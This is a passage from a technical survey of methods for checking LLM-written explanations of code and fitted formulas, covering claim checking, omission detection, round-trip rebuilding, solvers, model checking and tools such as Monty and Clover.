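| Wrong functionality | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Irrelevant content | 6.4% | 1.2% |

Functions with more dependencies were harder to check. The error rate for functionality was 2.6% for functions with no dependencies and 10.6% for those with more than ten.

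Even at these rates, false alarms are a serious problem when true errors are rare. The benchmark contains planted errors, so errors are more common in it than in ordinary summaries. In the ETF data, where the errors arose naturally, about 3% of the relevant descriptions were false. Suppose a checker reads 1,000 descriptions, of which 32 are false, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Even if it finds all 32 errors, it will also flag about 48 correct descriptions, so most of its warnings will be wrong. As models write better summaries, the share of wrong warnings will rise unless the checker improves too.

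Bae and colleagues tested ReFEree on 183 human-written descriptions of functions, and the results suggest that it sometimes reports faults in accurate descriptions. People rated the descriptions 4.94 out of 5 on average, so they contained very few errors. ReFEree's average score was 0.938, which means that about 6% of its answers reported a fault.

Running the code can show whether many of these warnings are correct. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, had a language model write tests from a comment and ran them on the code. They checked 540 generated comments by hand and found that the test results were a good guide to which were accurate, while existing automatic measures showed little or no relationship with accuracy. For convert_to_idn, a single run would show that the result is a string and not a list,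 but no run could show whether the function is useful in web crawlers.

### Omissions leave nothing to check

Bae and colleagues deliberately left completeness out of ReFEree. It checks only the sentences a summary contains, so it doesn't penalize omissions. Cutting the summary of convert_to_idn down to its third sentence would raise its score from 0.55 to 1, even though the summary would explain less. Uninformative sentences can also pass because, as Jiang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Correctness*, a sentence can be provably true of a function and still give the reader no information about what it does.

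Models have been poor at finding missing text, at least older models. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. On code changes from GitHub, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best F1 score, 40%. When the group inserted extra lines instead, the three models tested scored at least 86%. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores considerably, which supports the group's explanation that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to focus on where text is missing. An omission in a summary should be harder to find than a deleted line, because the summary uses different words from the code.

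LLM judges can still miss omissions. In an example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a judge that assessed a clinical note as a whole passed it despite a missing fact, but checking the facts one at a time revealed the gap. This kind of check requires a list of the facts the text should contain.

Researchers have tried several ways to measure completeness in code summaries:

- **Counting names.** Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Your Trace*, measured the share of functions, classes and variables that the documentation mentions. A system called RepoAgent, running GPT-5-mini, scored a perfect 1.000, but an LLM judge rated its helpfulness at only 0.449 out of 1. A text can name everything and explain very little.
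- **Counting explanations by hand.** In *Hierarchical Repository-Level Code Summarization for Business Applications Using Local LLMs* (2025), a function counted as covered only if the summary gave at least part of its purpose. GPT-4's summaries of whole files left out 9% of functions and 11% of variables.
- **Asking a model for a rating.** Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, had a model rate how much of a piece of COBOL code each summary covered. It found omissions in eight summaries, and experts confirmed them. This doesn't show how many omissions the model missed. The sample size is also unclear, since the text gives it as 100 but the results add up to 30.

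*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests summaries of meetings by changing one fact in the source and measuring how much the existing summary's likelihood falls under a language model. The likelihood should fall further if the summary includes the fact than if it leaves the fact out. This resembles a mutation test, except that the summary stays the same.

The group tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without. They measured how often a summary that omitted the fact got a higher omission score than one that included it; guessing would give 0.5. Four models scored 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best method that did not alter the source. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also affected the likelihoods, and after the group corrected for this, the scores fell to 0.59 to 0.62. The method also requires someone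 to choose the facts to test in advance.

Choosing the facts is easier for a program than for a meeting, because software can list every variable, constant and branch. For f = 2a − 0.5ab, the list would include both variables, their interaction and the point where the effect of a reverses. Running the formula can help remove terms that have no effect, so that a summary doesn't lose marks for omitting them. For convert_to_idn, the list would include the branch that returns an address unchanged if its hostname is already in ASCII. The summary omits this case, and none of ReFEree's 20 answers could have revealed the omission.

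## Rebuilding the formula from the explanation (2026)

Rebuilding a program from its explanation can reveal omissions that a claim-by-claim check misses. A reader who has only the explanation writes the program, and a computer compares the result with the original. If the explanation leaves out a term, the rebuilt program will usually lack it too, and the outputs will differ.

Mayrhuber and colleagues applied this test to fitted formulas in November 2026. Researchers had already used it for several years on ordinary code.

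### Earlier round trips with code

In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) built a spreadsheet tool for people who can't program. The user types a request, and Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, turns it into Python. The tool runs the code without showing it, then describes the code in English as a list of steps that the user can edit and resubmit. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, produce these descriptions.

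To test the descriptions, the group gave them back to Codex and ran the code it wrote. The output matched the original code's about 85% of the time, both for 126 requests based on questions from an online forum and for 191 requests from people who tried the tool. Codex could have written the wrong code from a correct description, so a mismatch didn't prove that the description was wrong.

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) turned the idea into a test of language models. A model describes a piece of code in at most 128 characters. The researchers delete the code, put the description in its place and ask the same model to write the missing code. The round trip succeeds if the program then passes its tests. They repeat this with three descriptions and average the results.

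In one example, Gemini Pro described part of a function that skips items it has returned recently:

- One description left out the condition that this part runs only when the list of recent items is full. The rebuilt code failed.
- Another included the condition. The rebuilt code passed, although it was written differently from the original.
- The last description picked out the newest item in the list instead of the oldest. The rebuilt code failed.

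The score was therefore 1/3, and the failures exposed both an omission and a false claim.

Sometimes the surrounding code makes the missing part so obvious that a model can write it without a description. Allamanis and colleagues measured this by replacing the description with "TODO: Implement." On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Gemini Nano 2 succeeded 18.9% of the time with its own descriptions, only 3.7 percentage points more than without them. DeepSeek-Coder 33B succeeded 40.2% of the time with its own descriptions, 30.4 points more than without them.

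They used round trips to compare models, and the scores on HumanEval correlated at 0.96 with a standard measure of coding ability. An average over many programs can rank models correctly even if some individual passes are undeserved. Mayrhuber and colleagues rely on the test more heavily, because they judge a particular explanation faithful on the basis of a single pass.

The original and rebuilt formulas can also be compared exactly. In *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024), a language model translates a logical formula into English and back, and a theorem prover checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

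### The gap and the five levels of detail

Mayrhuber and colleagues start with a formula fitted by PySR, a symbolic regression program. One copy of Llama 3 8B, the explainer, receives the formula and describes it in words. Another copy, the extractor, receives only the description at first and writes down the formula it expresses. Software then compares the two formulas numerically, using this measure:

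δ = max |g(x) − f(x)|

Here f is the fitted formula, g is the formula rebuilt from the explanation, and x is a set of input values. The gap δ is the largest difference between their outputs. The software estimates δ from 200 inputs spread uniformly over the allowed ranges, so it can miss a larger difference at other inputs. The explanation passes if δ is at most 0.02 standard deviations of the target, the quantity the formula predicts.

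The explainer's instructions have five levels of detail:

| Level | What the explanation should describe |
|---|---|
| 0 | The overall trend and the direction of effects |
| 1 | The individual terms and their directions |
| 2 | The relative size of the effects |
| 3 | Nonlinear effects and interactions |
| 4 | The full mathematical meaning of every term |

The process starts at level 0 and moves up a level each time the explanation fails. It stops when an explanation passes or when level 4 fails. The extractor gets up to two attempts at each level. The aim is to find the simplest explanation that is still faithful.

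The group describes this as an evolutionary search in which explanations are the candidates and the gap measures their fitness. Genetic programming breeds new formulas from earlier ones, but here the explainer writes each new explanation from the formula and the next level's instructions, without building on the one that failed.

### A small example

Suppose the fitted formula is f = 2.008a − 0.5ab, and both inputs range from 0 to 6. If the data are spread evenly over that range and the formula fits them perfectly, the target's standard deviation is about 3.13, so the tolerance is about 0.063.

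| Explanation | Rebuilt formula | Largest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Twice a, minus half of a times b" | 2a − 0.5ab | 0.048, when a is 6 | Pass |
| "About 2.008 times a" | 2.008a | 18, when a and b are both 6 | Fail |

The rounded coefficient passes because its error of 0.008 is multiplied by at most 6, which changes the output by at most 0.048. Dropping the interaction changes the output by up to 18.

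Some rounding errors are too large, though. If the coefficient of ab were 0.504 and the explanation rounded it to 0.5, the gap would be 0.004 × 36, or 0.144, which is more than twice the tolerance. The tolerance suits a reader who needs to calculate the output, so an explanation can fail even though it would be accurate enough for someone who only wants to know how a and b interact.

### Results from 250 runs

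The group fitted ten formulas to each of five data sets and tried to explain each formula five times, which gave 250 runs. An average run took about five minutes on an ordinary computer.

| Data set | R² of the formulas | Nodes in the formula's tree | Runs that passed | Median level of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.40–0.45 | 9–13 | 80% | 1 |
| Friedman #1 | 0.70–0.79 | 12–17 | 62% | 2 |
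| Friedman #2 | 0.997 | 3 | 100% | 1 |
| Synthetic polynomial | 0.990 | 7 | 88% | 2 |
| Synthetic trigonometric | 0.12–0.30 | 5–17 | 90% | 1 |
| All | | | 84.0% | 1 |

Only the diabetes data come from real measurements. By the end of level 1, the second of five levels, 57.2% of all runs had passed. The published percentages correspond to 10 passes at level 0, 133 at level 1, 33 at level 2, 23 at level 3 and 11 at level 4, with 40 failures.

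Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the number of nodes and the level of detail needed was 0.28, so node count accounted for only about 8% of the variation. Mayrhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may partly reflect the wording of their prompts.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of runs suggests. PySR found one formula for Friedman #2 and another for the polynomial, repeating each all ten times, so 100 of the 250 runs tested only two formulas. The other 150 runs tested at most 30 formulas.

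Llama 3 8B was already an old, small model when the study appeared, and the group didn't try any others. The 84.0% is therefore weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would explain the same formulas.

### Why poor models and simple formulas passed

The trigonometric formulas could pass despite fitting their data badly, because the test compares the explanation only with the fitted formula. The group considers this desirable.

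The data do affect the tolerance, however, which makes the test easier for poor models. If a formula's constants fit the data as well as possible, R² is roughly the variance of the formula's output divided by the variance of the target. At an R² of 0.12, the output's standard deviation is about 35% of the target's. A tolerance of 0.02 of the target's standard deviation is then nearly 0.06 of the output's, almost three times as wide as for a perfect fit. Basing the tolerance on the output's standard deviation would remove this advantage.

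Friedman #2 was easy for a different reason. Its fitted formula was only x₁x₂, so "the output is x₁ times x₂" describes it completely, and there are no coefficients to round. Without those 50 runs, the overall pass rate would be 80%.

Friedman #1 was the hardest data set. Its formulas had 12 to 17 nodes, and PySR only partly recovered a term containing the sine of a product. In 19 of the 50 runs, even the most detailed explanation failed.

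### Can an unfaithful explanation pass?

A study of code summaries gives some reason to trust round-trip scores. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rebuild Python functions from summaries, then measured how often the original and rebuilt functions gave the same output. To test this score, two people compared pairs of summaries of the same function, and agreed on which was more correct in 84 cases. The round-trip score was higher for the summary they chose in 96% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored the summaries by reading them alongside the code, scored the chosen summary higher in 60%. Ties counted as disagreements, which may have lowered Claude's agreement rate if it often gave both summaries the same score.

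But a good average score doesn't guarantee that any particular pass is deserved, and the passes at level 1 are puzzling. An explanation needs numbers to pass, but level 1 only requires terms and directions. For example, a level 1 explanation of 2a − 0.5ab might be "a term in a raises the output, and a term combining a and b lowers it". That is also true of 3a − ab, yet the two formulas differ by 12 when a and b are both 6, almost 200 times the tolerance in the example above.

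At least 83 of the 133 passes at level 1 came from data sets other than Friedman #2. Many of those formulas presumably had coefficients that an extractor couldn't guess, so either the explainer gave more detail than level 1 called for or the extractor got the numbers in some other way. If the explainer often gave the numbers, the level at which a run passed is a weaker indicator of how simple the explanation was.

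The extractor could have got information about the original formula from its retry prompt. The published algorithm allows a second attempt only if the extractor fails to produce a formula, but the results section describes second attempts in which the prompt included the extractor's wrong formula and the size of its error. Calculating that error requires the original formula, so these prompts gave the extractor information that isn't in the explanation.

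Suppose an explanation of 2a − 0.5ab gives every detail except the coefficient of a, and the extractor guesses a − 0.5ab. The largest error is 6. If the prompt includes this error and the extractor also has the upper limit of a, which is 6, it can work out that its guessed coefficient is off by 1, so the true one is 0 or 2. If the explanation also describes the output as rising with a when b is small, the coefficient must be 2. The explanation passes, although a person reading it would still not know the coefficient.

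Experiments on related tasks show that such hints can matter:

- Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, gave models up to three more attempts at 500 incorrect translations from English into logic. When told only to try again, the models succeeded in 4.8% of cases. With a short diagnosis of the error they succeeded in 22.8%, and when the prompt included correct formulas, in 62.6%.
- Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, had one model translate a formal specification into English and another compare the translation with the original request. Letting the translator see the request made the final verdicts less accurate, by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points. The group's explanation is that a translator who knows what the specification should say tends to repeat it.

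Most of the passes in the formula study came on the extractor's first attempt, so hints can't explain the whole 84.0%. The researchers could measure the hints' effect with a control that gives the extractor the same hints but an empty explanation, much as Allamanis and colleagues did with "TODO: Implement."

Each run allows up to ten extractions and stops at the first success, so a run can pass by luck. If every explanation in a run were so vague that an extractor would rebuild the right formula only one time in five, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten would be 89%.

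Chance seems to have played a part. On four of the five data sets, the level needed to pass varied more between repeated runs on the same formula than between different formulas. The level at which a run stops may therefore not be the lowest that works. A fairer test would be to have new extractors read the accepted explanation several times, without hints, and to report how many succeed.

An explainer can pass by copying the formula into its explanation, as in "the output is 2a − 0.5ab". Allamanis and colleagues warn that a model could get a perfect score by repeating its input. Their 128-character limit makes this harder for code, but many formulas are shorter than that. *The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that rejects mathematical notation, but the same formula written in words, "two times a, minus half of a times b", would still get through.

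Dristi and Dwyer handle the problem with a separate score for abstraction. Three models each write three programs from the same summary, and the more the programs differ, the higher the summary scores for abstraction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries scored 0.88 out of 1 for correctness, but they often listed the code's steps one by one. Most of the current models Dristi and Dwyer tested scored only 0.25 to 0.50 for abstraction.

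A round trip can miss false or invented statements, because the extractor needs only enough information to rebuild the formula and can ignore everything else. Suppose an explanation reads: "The output is 2a − 0.5ab. Raising a always raises the output, because a measures demand." The second sentence is false when b is above 4, and nothing in the formula supports the reason it gives, but the explanation would still pass with a gap of zero. The round trip would also miss the wine chatbot's remark about proline and flavour if it appeared beside a correct formula. The method is good at finding omissions, but it needs to be paired with a claim-by-claim check.

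**Shared misunderstandings.** The explainer and the extractor may use words in the same unusual way. Liu and colleagues found an example in Python, which numbers list items from zero. When they asked Codex for "the item in position 1", it returned the second item. If a description used that phrase for the second item, Codex would rebuild the code perfectly, but most spreadsheet users would expect the first item. The group avoided this by adding 1 to such numbers before showing them to users and subtracting it before sending them to Codex.

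In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) describe the same risk for newer models. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to translate Texas traffic and wildlife laws into logic, back into English and into logic again. They treat agreement between the two logical versions as necessary but not sufficient, because both can have the same wrong meaning. In the formula study the original formula is known, so a pass shows that the extractor recovered it, but not that a person would read the explanation the same way, especially when the same model wrote and read it.

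### Can a faithful explanation fail?

A round trip translates a program into a description and back, and either step can go wrong. In July 2026, Hamidi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 40 faulty Python functions and rebuild them from the descriptions, ten times each. The rebuilt functions, or mutants, show how much can change in a round trip, though the researchers wanted these differences because they use the mutants to evaluate software tests.

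| Behaviour of the rebuilt function | Broad description | Precise description |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original in every test | 0.25% | 2.0% |
| Runs, but gives different results | 70.75% | 65.5% |
| Fails to run properly | 28.74% | 32.75% |

These figures exaggerate the noise in an ordinary round trip. Exact copies of the original code don't count as mutants, so the table leaves out the most successful rebuilds. GPT-4o-mini also lacked information about the rest of each project, which the researchers think contributed to the crashes. The original functions contained bugs, so a rebuilt function that accidentally fixed one would count as different. That difference would correctly show that the description gave the intended behaviour instead of the actual behaviour.

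Small models can fail to rebuild nearly all long formulas from their English translations. Clark and Katz had three small models translate 1,000 correct logical formulas into English and back, and only 0.9% passed by majority vote.

These results don't show which translation failed. Suau and colleagues separated the two by having every model read every other model's texts. They used 16 models and 2,450 arithmetic formulas with 2 to 8 operators, which is close to the range of sizes in the study by Mayrhuber and colleagues. One model turned each formula into a word problem without mathematical symbols, another turned it back, and algebra software checked whether the formulas were equivalent. Four of the combinations show how much the reader matters:

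| Writer | Read by Qwen3-8B | Read by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 92.9% |

A stronger reader is hardly better at recovering the formula from Qwen3-8B's explanations, so most of them probably don't contain the right one. GPT-5's explanations usually do, but Qwen3-8B still fails to recover the formula from them more than half the time. A test that used only Qwen3-8B as the reader would wrongly reject many of GPT-5's explanations.

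Across all the combinations, at least 73.6% of failures involved a text from which none of the 16 models recovered the formula. The researchers attribute these failures to the writer. For the four strongest writers, however, 60–97% of failures were due to the reader. Even when Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters received formulas in an unambiguous computer notation, they recovered only 85–88%.

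Qwen3-8B scored 19.8% with its own texts, far below the older Llama 3 8B's 84.0%. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that the formula study made passing much easier by allowing mathematical notation, several levels of detail and repeated attempts. The 92.9% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that newer models can convey most formulas of this size in words, at least when the constants are whole numbers from 1 to 10.

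Using several extractors reduces the risk of rejecting a good explanation, but it also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Reporting the share of extractors that recover the formula avoids having to choose between these risks. An explanation that lets nine out of ten extractors recover the formula is better than one that lets only one do so, even though both would pass if one success were enough.

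Mayrhuber and colleagues agree that extraction is the main source of variation. They suggest giving the extractor clearer instructions about the variables, more examples or special training. They attribute the remaining failures to formulas that are too complex for the model to describe, or so awkward that the model could only convey them by copying them out. Because the study used one model for both roles, it can't show how many of the 40 failures came from the extractor.

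The group plans to test other model sizes and temperatures (settings that control how much a model's answers vary), and to control the size of the formulas more carefully. They also plan to study whether domain experts find level 1 explanations useful or would understand longer ones better. In the LENS experiment, explanations that judges had rated highly didn't improve people's results, which is a good reason to measure understanding directly. For example, the experts could predict how the output changes when b goes from 3 to 5, and their predictions could be checked against the formula.

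## Checking claims with model checkers and solvers (2026)

The round trip for formulas compared outputs at 200 sampled inputs, so it could miss differences at other inputs. A solver is a program that takes a precise mathematical statement and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist, so it can settle some claims for every allowed input.

English sentences are rarely precise enough for a solver. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example "the list should be sorted before merging". A programmer understands this, but a computer can't test it until someone rewrites it as an assertion, a condition that is either true or false at a given point in the program's run. Here the assertion would be that no item is larger than the one after it.

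### Asking for a counterexample

Take the claim "Raising a raises the output" about f = 2a − 0.5ab, where a and b can each be anything from 0 to 6. The derivative of f with respect to a is 2 − 0.5b. If it is negative for any allowed b, the claim is false, so the question for the solver is:

Is there a b with 0 ≤ b ≤ 6 and 2 − 0.5b < 0?

The solver might return b = 5, where the derivative is −0.5. Anyone can confirm this by running the formula with b = 5, where raising a from 1 to 2 lowers the output from −0.5 to −1. If b could only be between 0 and 3, the derivative would never fall below 0.5. The solver would then find no b that makes the derivative negative, which would prove the claim.

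Błądek and Krawiec (2019), in *Solving Symbolic Regression Problems with Formal Constraints*, used this method to steer genetic programming towards formulas with required properties, but it can also check explanations. Instead of using a derivative, they compare two inputs and require the larger one to give the larger output. This also works for formulas with a max or a ReLU, which have corners where the derivative is undefined.

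Other claims about f can go to the solver in the same way:

| Claim | What the solver looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The output is never above 12 | An output above 12 | Proved |
| The output is never negative | An output below 0 | Refuted: a = 1 and b = 6 give −1 |
| Each extra unit of a adds 2 | An input where it adds some other amount | Refuted: it adds 1 when b = 2 |
| Once b passes 4, raising a lowers the output | A b above 4 where it doesn't | Proved |

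Small differences in wording can change the result. If b ranged from 0 to 4, "raising a never lowers the output" would be true, but "raising a always raises the output" would be false, because a has no effect when b is 4. Someone has to decide which of the two is the right reading of the explanation.

To check a claim about a scheduling rule, the solver should search for a decision that contradicts the claim. Zhu and colleagues claim that their three-variable rule favours jobs with less work remaining. To test this, the solver would search for two jobs that differ only in remaining work, where the rule picks the one with more. The earlier example with a weight of 4 and a processing time of 8 is one such pair.

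A simpler method, interval arithmetic, calculates bounds on the derivative from the ranges of the inputs. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021) describes it as pessimistic. For example, suppose the derivative is 1 + b − 0.5b and b is between 0 and 3. This simplifies to 1 + 0.5b, which is never below 1. But interval arithmetic treats the two b's as if they could differ, so its lower bound is 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and it can't confirm that the derivative is positive. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021) warns that such wide bounds may lead a search to reject good formulas. Evolved formulas often repeat variables, so a claim may be true even when this method fails to confirm it.

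The statement given to the solver must also use the program's own arithmetic, including protected division. Running the program on each counterexample will expose some mismatches, but when the solver returns a proof, there is no counterexample to run, so a mismatch can go unnoticed.

### Grading answers about decisions

Whether a decision is good can depend on later events that are partly random. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested whether language models understand such decisions well enough to explain them.

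A Markov decision process describes each task by listing the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. On a slippery grid, for example, an agent that tries to move right might reach the intended square 80% of the time and slide sideways otherwise. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, so a dispatching rule is a policy for a workshop.

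A probabilistic model checker can compute the exact chance of reaching a goal from every state, assuming the best possible choices from then on. Suppose a robot is next to its goal. Moving right reaches the goal 80% of the time and otherwise drops the robot into a hole. Moving up always leads to a square where the best chance of success is 90%. Moving up is better, so an explanation that recommends moving right because the goal is close would be wrong.

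Gross and Spieker used the model checker Storm as an oracle for ten types of question. They also ranked the possible test cases by how hard they expected them to be:

| Question | How Storm's results settle it | Cases ranked as harder |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is success from this state? | The best achievable probability | Probability near 50% |
| Which action is best, or worst? | The chance of success after each action | Few correct actions among many |
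| How do all the actions rank? | The same chances, with ties in either order | Two nearly equal actions |
| Which of two states is more promising, or safer? | The chance of success, or of danger | Two nearly equal states |
| Must every successful run pass through this state? | Whether the goal is still reachable without it | A state on many paths |
| Which of two states must every successful run pass through? | The same test | A wrong option on many paths |
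| Does this group contain such a state? | The same test for each member | A member on many paths |
| Does this group contain a dead end? | Whether any member has no chance of success | A member with almost no chance |

The prompts described the task and the state in words, and the models replied in a fixed format that software could grade. Each model answered up to 20 cases of each type in seven environments, including a river-crossing puzzle, a stock market and a dam. The job-shop environment, where jobs take random amounts of time and must all finish by a deadline, is the closest to the scheduling rules in *EvoSpeak*.

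| Answers from | All seven environments | Job shop | Best action in the job shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step before answering, scored 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle and 0.98 on a water-measuring puzzle, both classics it had probably seen in training. In the job shop, it did barely better than guessing overall and slightly worse on the best action. With 20 cases, 0.25 and 0.30 would be five and six correct answers, so the difference means little.

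In four environments, every score for "more promising" and "safer" is exactly 0 or 1, even for random guessing, which suggests that there was only one case of each. These scores make the averages less reliable because they count as much as scores based on 20 cases. Leaving them out changes the averages to 0.83 for Qwen3.5, 0.72 for Gemma 4 31B, 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B and 0.47 for random guessing. The two larger models still lead, but Gemma 3 1B no longer does worse than random guessing.

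Some scores also seem to include partial credit, although Gross and Spieker describe exact grading. Random guesses scored between 0.45 and 0.75 on the probability question, but a random number would almost never equal the exact probability.

Choosing hard cases instead of random ones had a modest effect. It lowered the score in 75 of 220 comparisons, raised it in 61 and made no difference in 84 (p = 0.035). Part of this effect is unrelated to understanding, because a "hard" best-action case has few correct actions and a guess is less likely to succeed. The random guesser's score on that question fell in all seven environments.

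### Does a faithful explainer need to pass this test?

The models answered questions about the best possible behaviour in an environment. None had to write an explanation or describe a particular policy. Gross and Spieker argue that a model must still be able to answer such questions correctly to explain any policy faithfully, because every explanation of a decision breaks down into claims about the environment, such as "this action is unsafe".

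This is convincing for explanations that judge a decision. A model can't reliably say that a rule chose the safest machine if it doesn't know which machine is safest. But the explanation "this rule picks the job with the shortest next operation" can be completely faithful even if the model doesn't know whether that is a good choice. Most of the explanations of formulas and scheduling rules in earlier sections needed claims of this second kind, about what the program computes, so passing the test isn't necessary for them.

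Gross and Spieker accept that passing isn't sufficient either. A model that knows the best action might assume that the policy chose that action for the right reason, or even that the policy chose it at all. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake when it described what the altered heap was meant to do.

The same method could test claims about a particular policy. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so a model checker can compute how often the policy succeeds and check a claim such as "this rule finishes every job on time in at least 90% of runs". Gross and Spieker point out that such questions fit their method, but they didn't test any.

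### Translating the sentence can go wrong

Gross and Spieker avoided free text by asking for answers in a fixed format. A person or a language model must translate a plain-language explanation into formal statements before a solver can check it. The solver's proof applies only to the translation, so a false claim can pass if it is mistranslated.

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built a system called Monty to make this step more reliable. One of their example assertions is that after an item is inserted into a list at a valid position, that position should hold the item. A list of two items has three valid positions, because the new item can also go at the end. One translation required the position to be less than the length of the list, so it would never check insertions at the end. Another compared the items in a way that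 crashes if the inserted item is null, Java's marker for a missing value.

Monty works as follows:

1. A language model writes five candidate translations.
2. Software discards any that don't compile, then runs the rest with the code on random inputs to see whether they hold.
3. The model translates each candidate back into English. It then compares this text with the original clause by clause, looking for anything missing, added or contradictory, and gives a score from −1 to 1.
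4. The model repeats the comparison eight times, and Monty drops candidates that average below 0.6.
5. Monty keeps the best candidate that holds for the code and the best one that doesn't. If both exist, it shows the user a concrete case on which they disagree, such as inserting null, and asks what should happen.

Keeping candidate translations that fail on the code is important for checking explanations, because a system that assumed every sentence was true would pick whichever translation made the sentence true.

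The table gives the results for GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI:

| Statements to translate | Correct on the first attempt | Correct when Monty returned an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 416 true statements, worded by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 92.8% |
| 39 statements written by a person | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| 20 statements about code with planted bugs | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 66 deliberately wrong or misleading statements | 54.5% | 61.3% |

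Newer models made fewer errors on a sample of 96 statements from the first row. GPT-5.5 was correct on 88.5% of first attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 on 90.6%. With Monty, 95.6% of the answers returned for GPT-5.5 and 92.6% of those for Claude Opus 4.8 were correct.

The last row matters most for checking explanations, because checks need to catch false statements. Liu and colleagues found that models tend to write assertions that look valid, even when the original sentence is wrong. For f, a model might turn "raising a raises the output" into "raising a raises the output when b is below 4". The solver would prove the second statement, so the false sentence would pass. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 only on true statements, so it is unclear how often these newer models make this mistake.

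Hiding the program from the translator might help, as hiding the original request did in *claimcheck*. A translator given the variables and their ranges, but not the formula, would be less able to correct the explanation.

The clause-by-clause comparison is only a weak filter. Across all the data sets, it scored a correct translation higher than an incorrect one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The four alternatives Liu and colleagues tried managed between 61% and 62%. In the list example, the translation that crashes on null got a perfect score. Liu and colleagues used random tests instead of a proof to decide which translations were correct, so they may have counted some as correct that fail on rare inputs.

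### Proving that an argument holds together

An explanation can be logically consistent and still be false. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) separate checking whether the code supports the explanation's claims from checking whether those claims support its conclusion. They automated only the second check. For f, that check would accept "b never exceeds 3, so raising a always raises the output" even if b can reach 6.

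Gemini 2.0 Flash explained 20 bugs, five times each, in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. People judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. A model then translated each explanation into logical facts, and software checked whether these facts implied the bug. With one translation per explanation, the software verified only 18 of the 88, mostly because the model left out facts that were in the explanation. Combining five translations raised this to 36. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro as translator, one translation per explanation was enough to verify 27.

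Sistla and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether 20 pairs of programs were equivalent. It reasoned wrongly about eight pairs, and the software caught six of these errors. In one, the model assumed that has_value and IsEmpty were exact opposites because of their names. The software treated the functions as unrelated because their names differed. This cautious approach also led it to reject three correct answers, including one about a program that replaced a switch statement with an equivalent series of if statements.

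### Clover's six comparisons

A proof that a statement is true doesn't show that it is complete. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the statement "The result is at least as large as every number in the list" is true, but for the list [3, 5, 2] it would also allow 100. A full description must add that the result is in the list.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tests for both problems by comparing three versions of the same information: the code, a plain-language description called a docstring, and formal annotations. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, proves that the code satisfies the annotations. For the other five checks, GPT-4 rebuilds one version from another, and the system compares the result with the original. It compares code by running it on five inputs, annotations by using Dafny to prove them equivalent, and docstrings by asking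 GPT-4 whether they mean the same thing.

The test set had 60 textbook programs, each with a correct version and four incorrect ones. With up to ten attempts at each check, Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct versions (87%) and none of the 240 incorrect ones. In one group, only the docstring was wrong, which is the closest case to a false explanation of a correct program:

| Check | Wrong docstrings rejected | Correct versions rejected |
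|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the annotations from the docstring | 90% | 12% |
| Rebuild the docstring from the code | 90% | 0% |
| Rebuild the code from the docstring | 62% | 7% |
| Rebuild the docstring from the annotations | 57% | 0% |

No single check caught everything. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 often overlooked omissions and additions when comparing docstrings, as long as the texts didn't contradict each other. Dafny's comparison of annotations is exact, but it depends on GPT-4 to translate the docstring first. Most of its rejections of correct versions happened because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny code.

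Clover also found errors that nobody had planted. It could handle 33 programs from an existing collection of human-written Dafny code, and it rejected nine of them. Six of the nine were faulty, and five of those six had docstrings that contradicted the formal conditions for using the program.

### Proving the claims before writing the explanation

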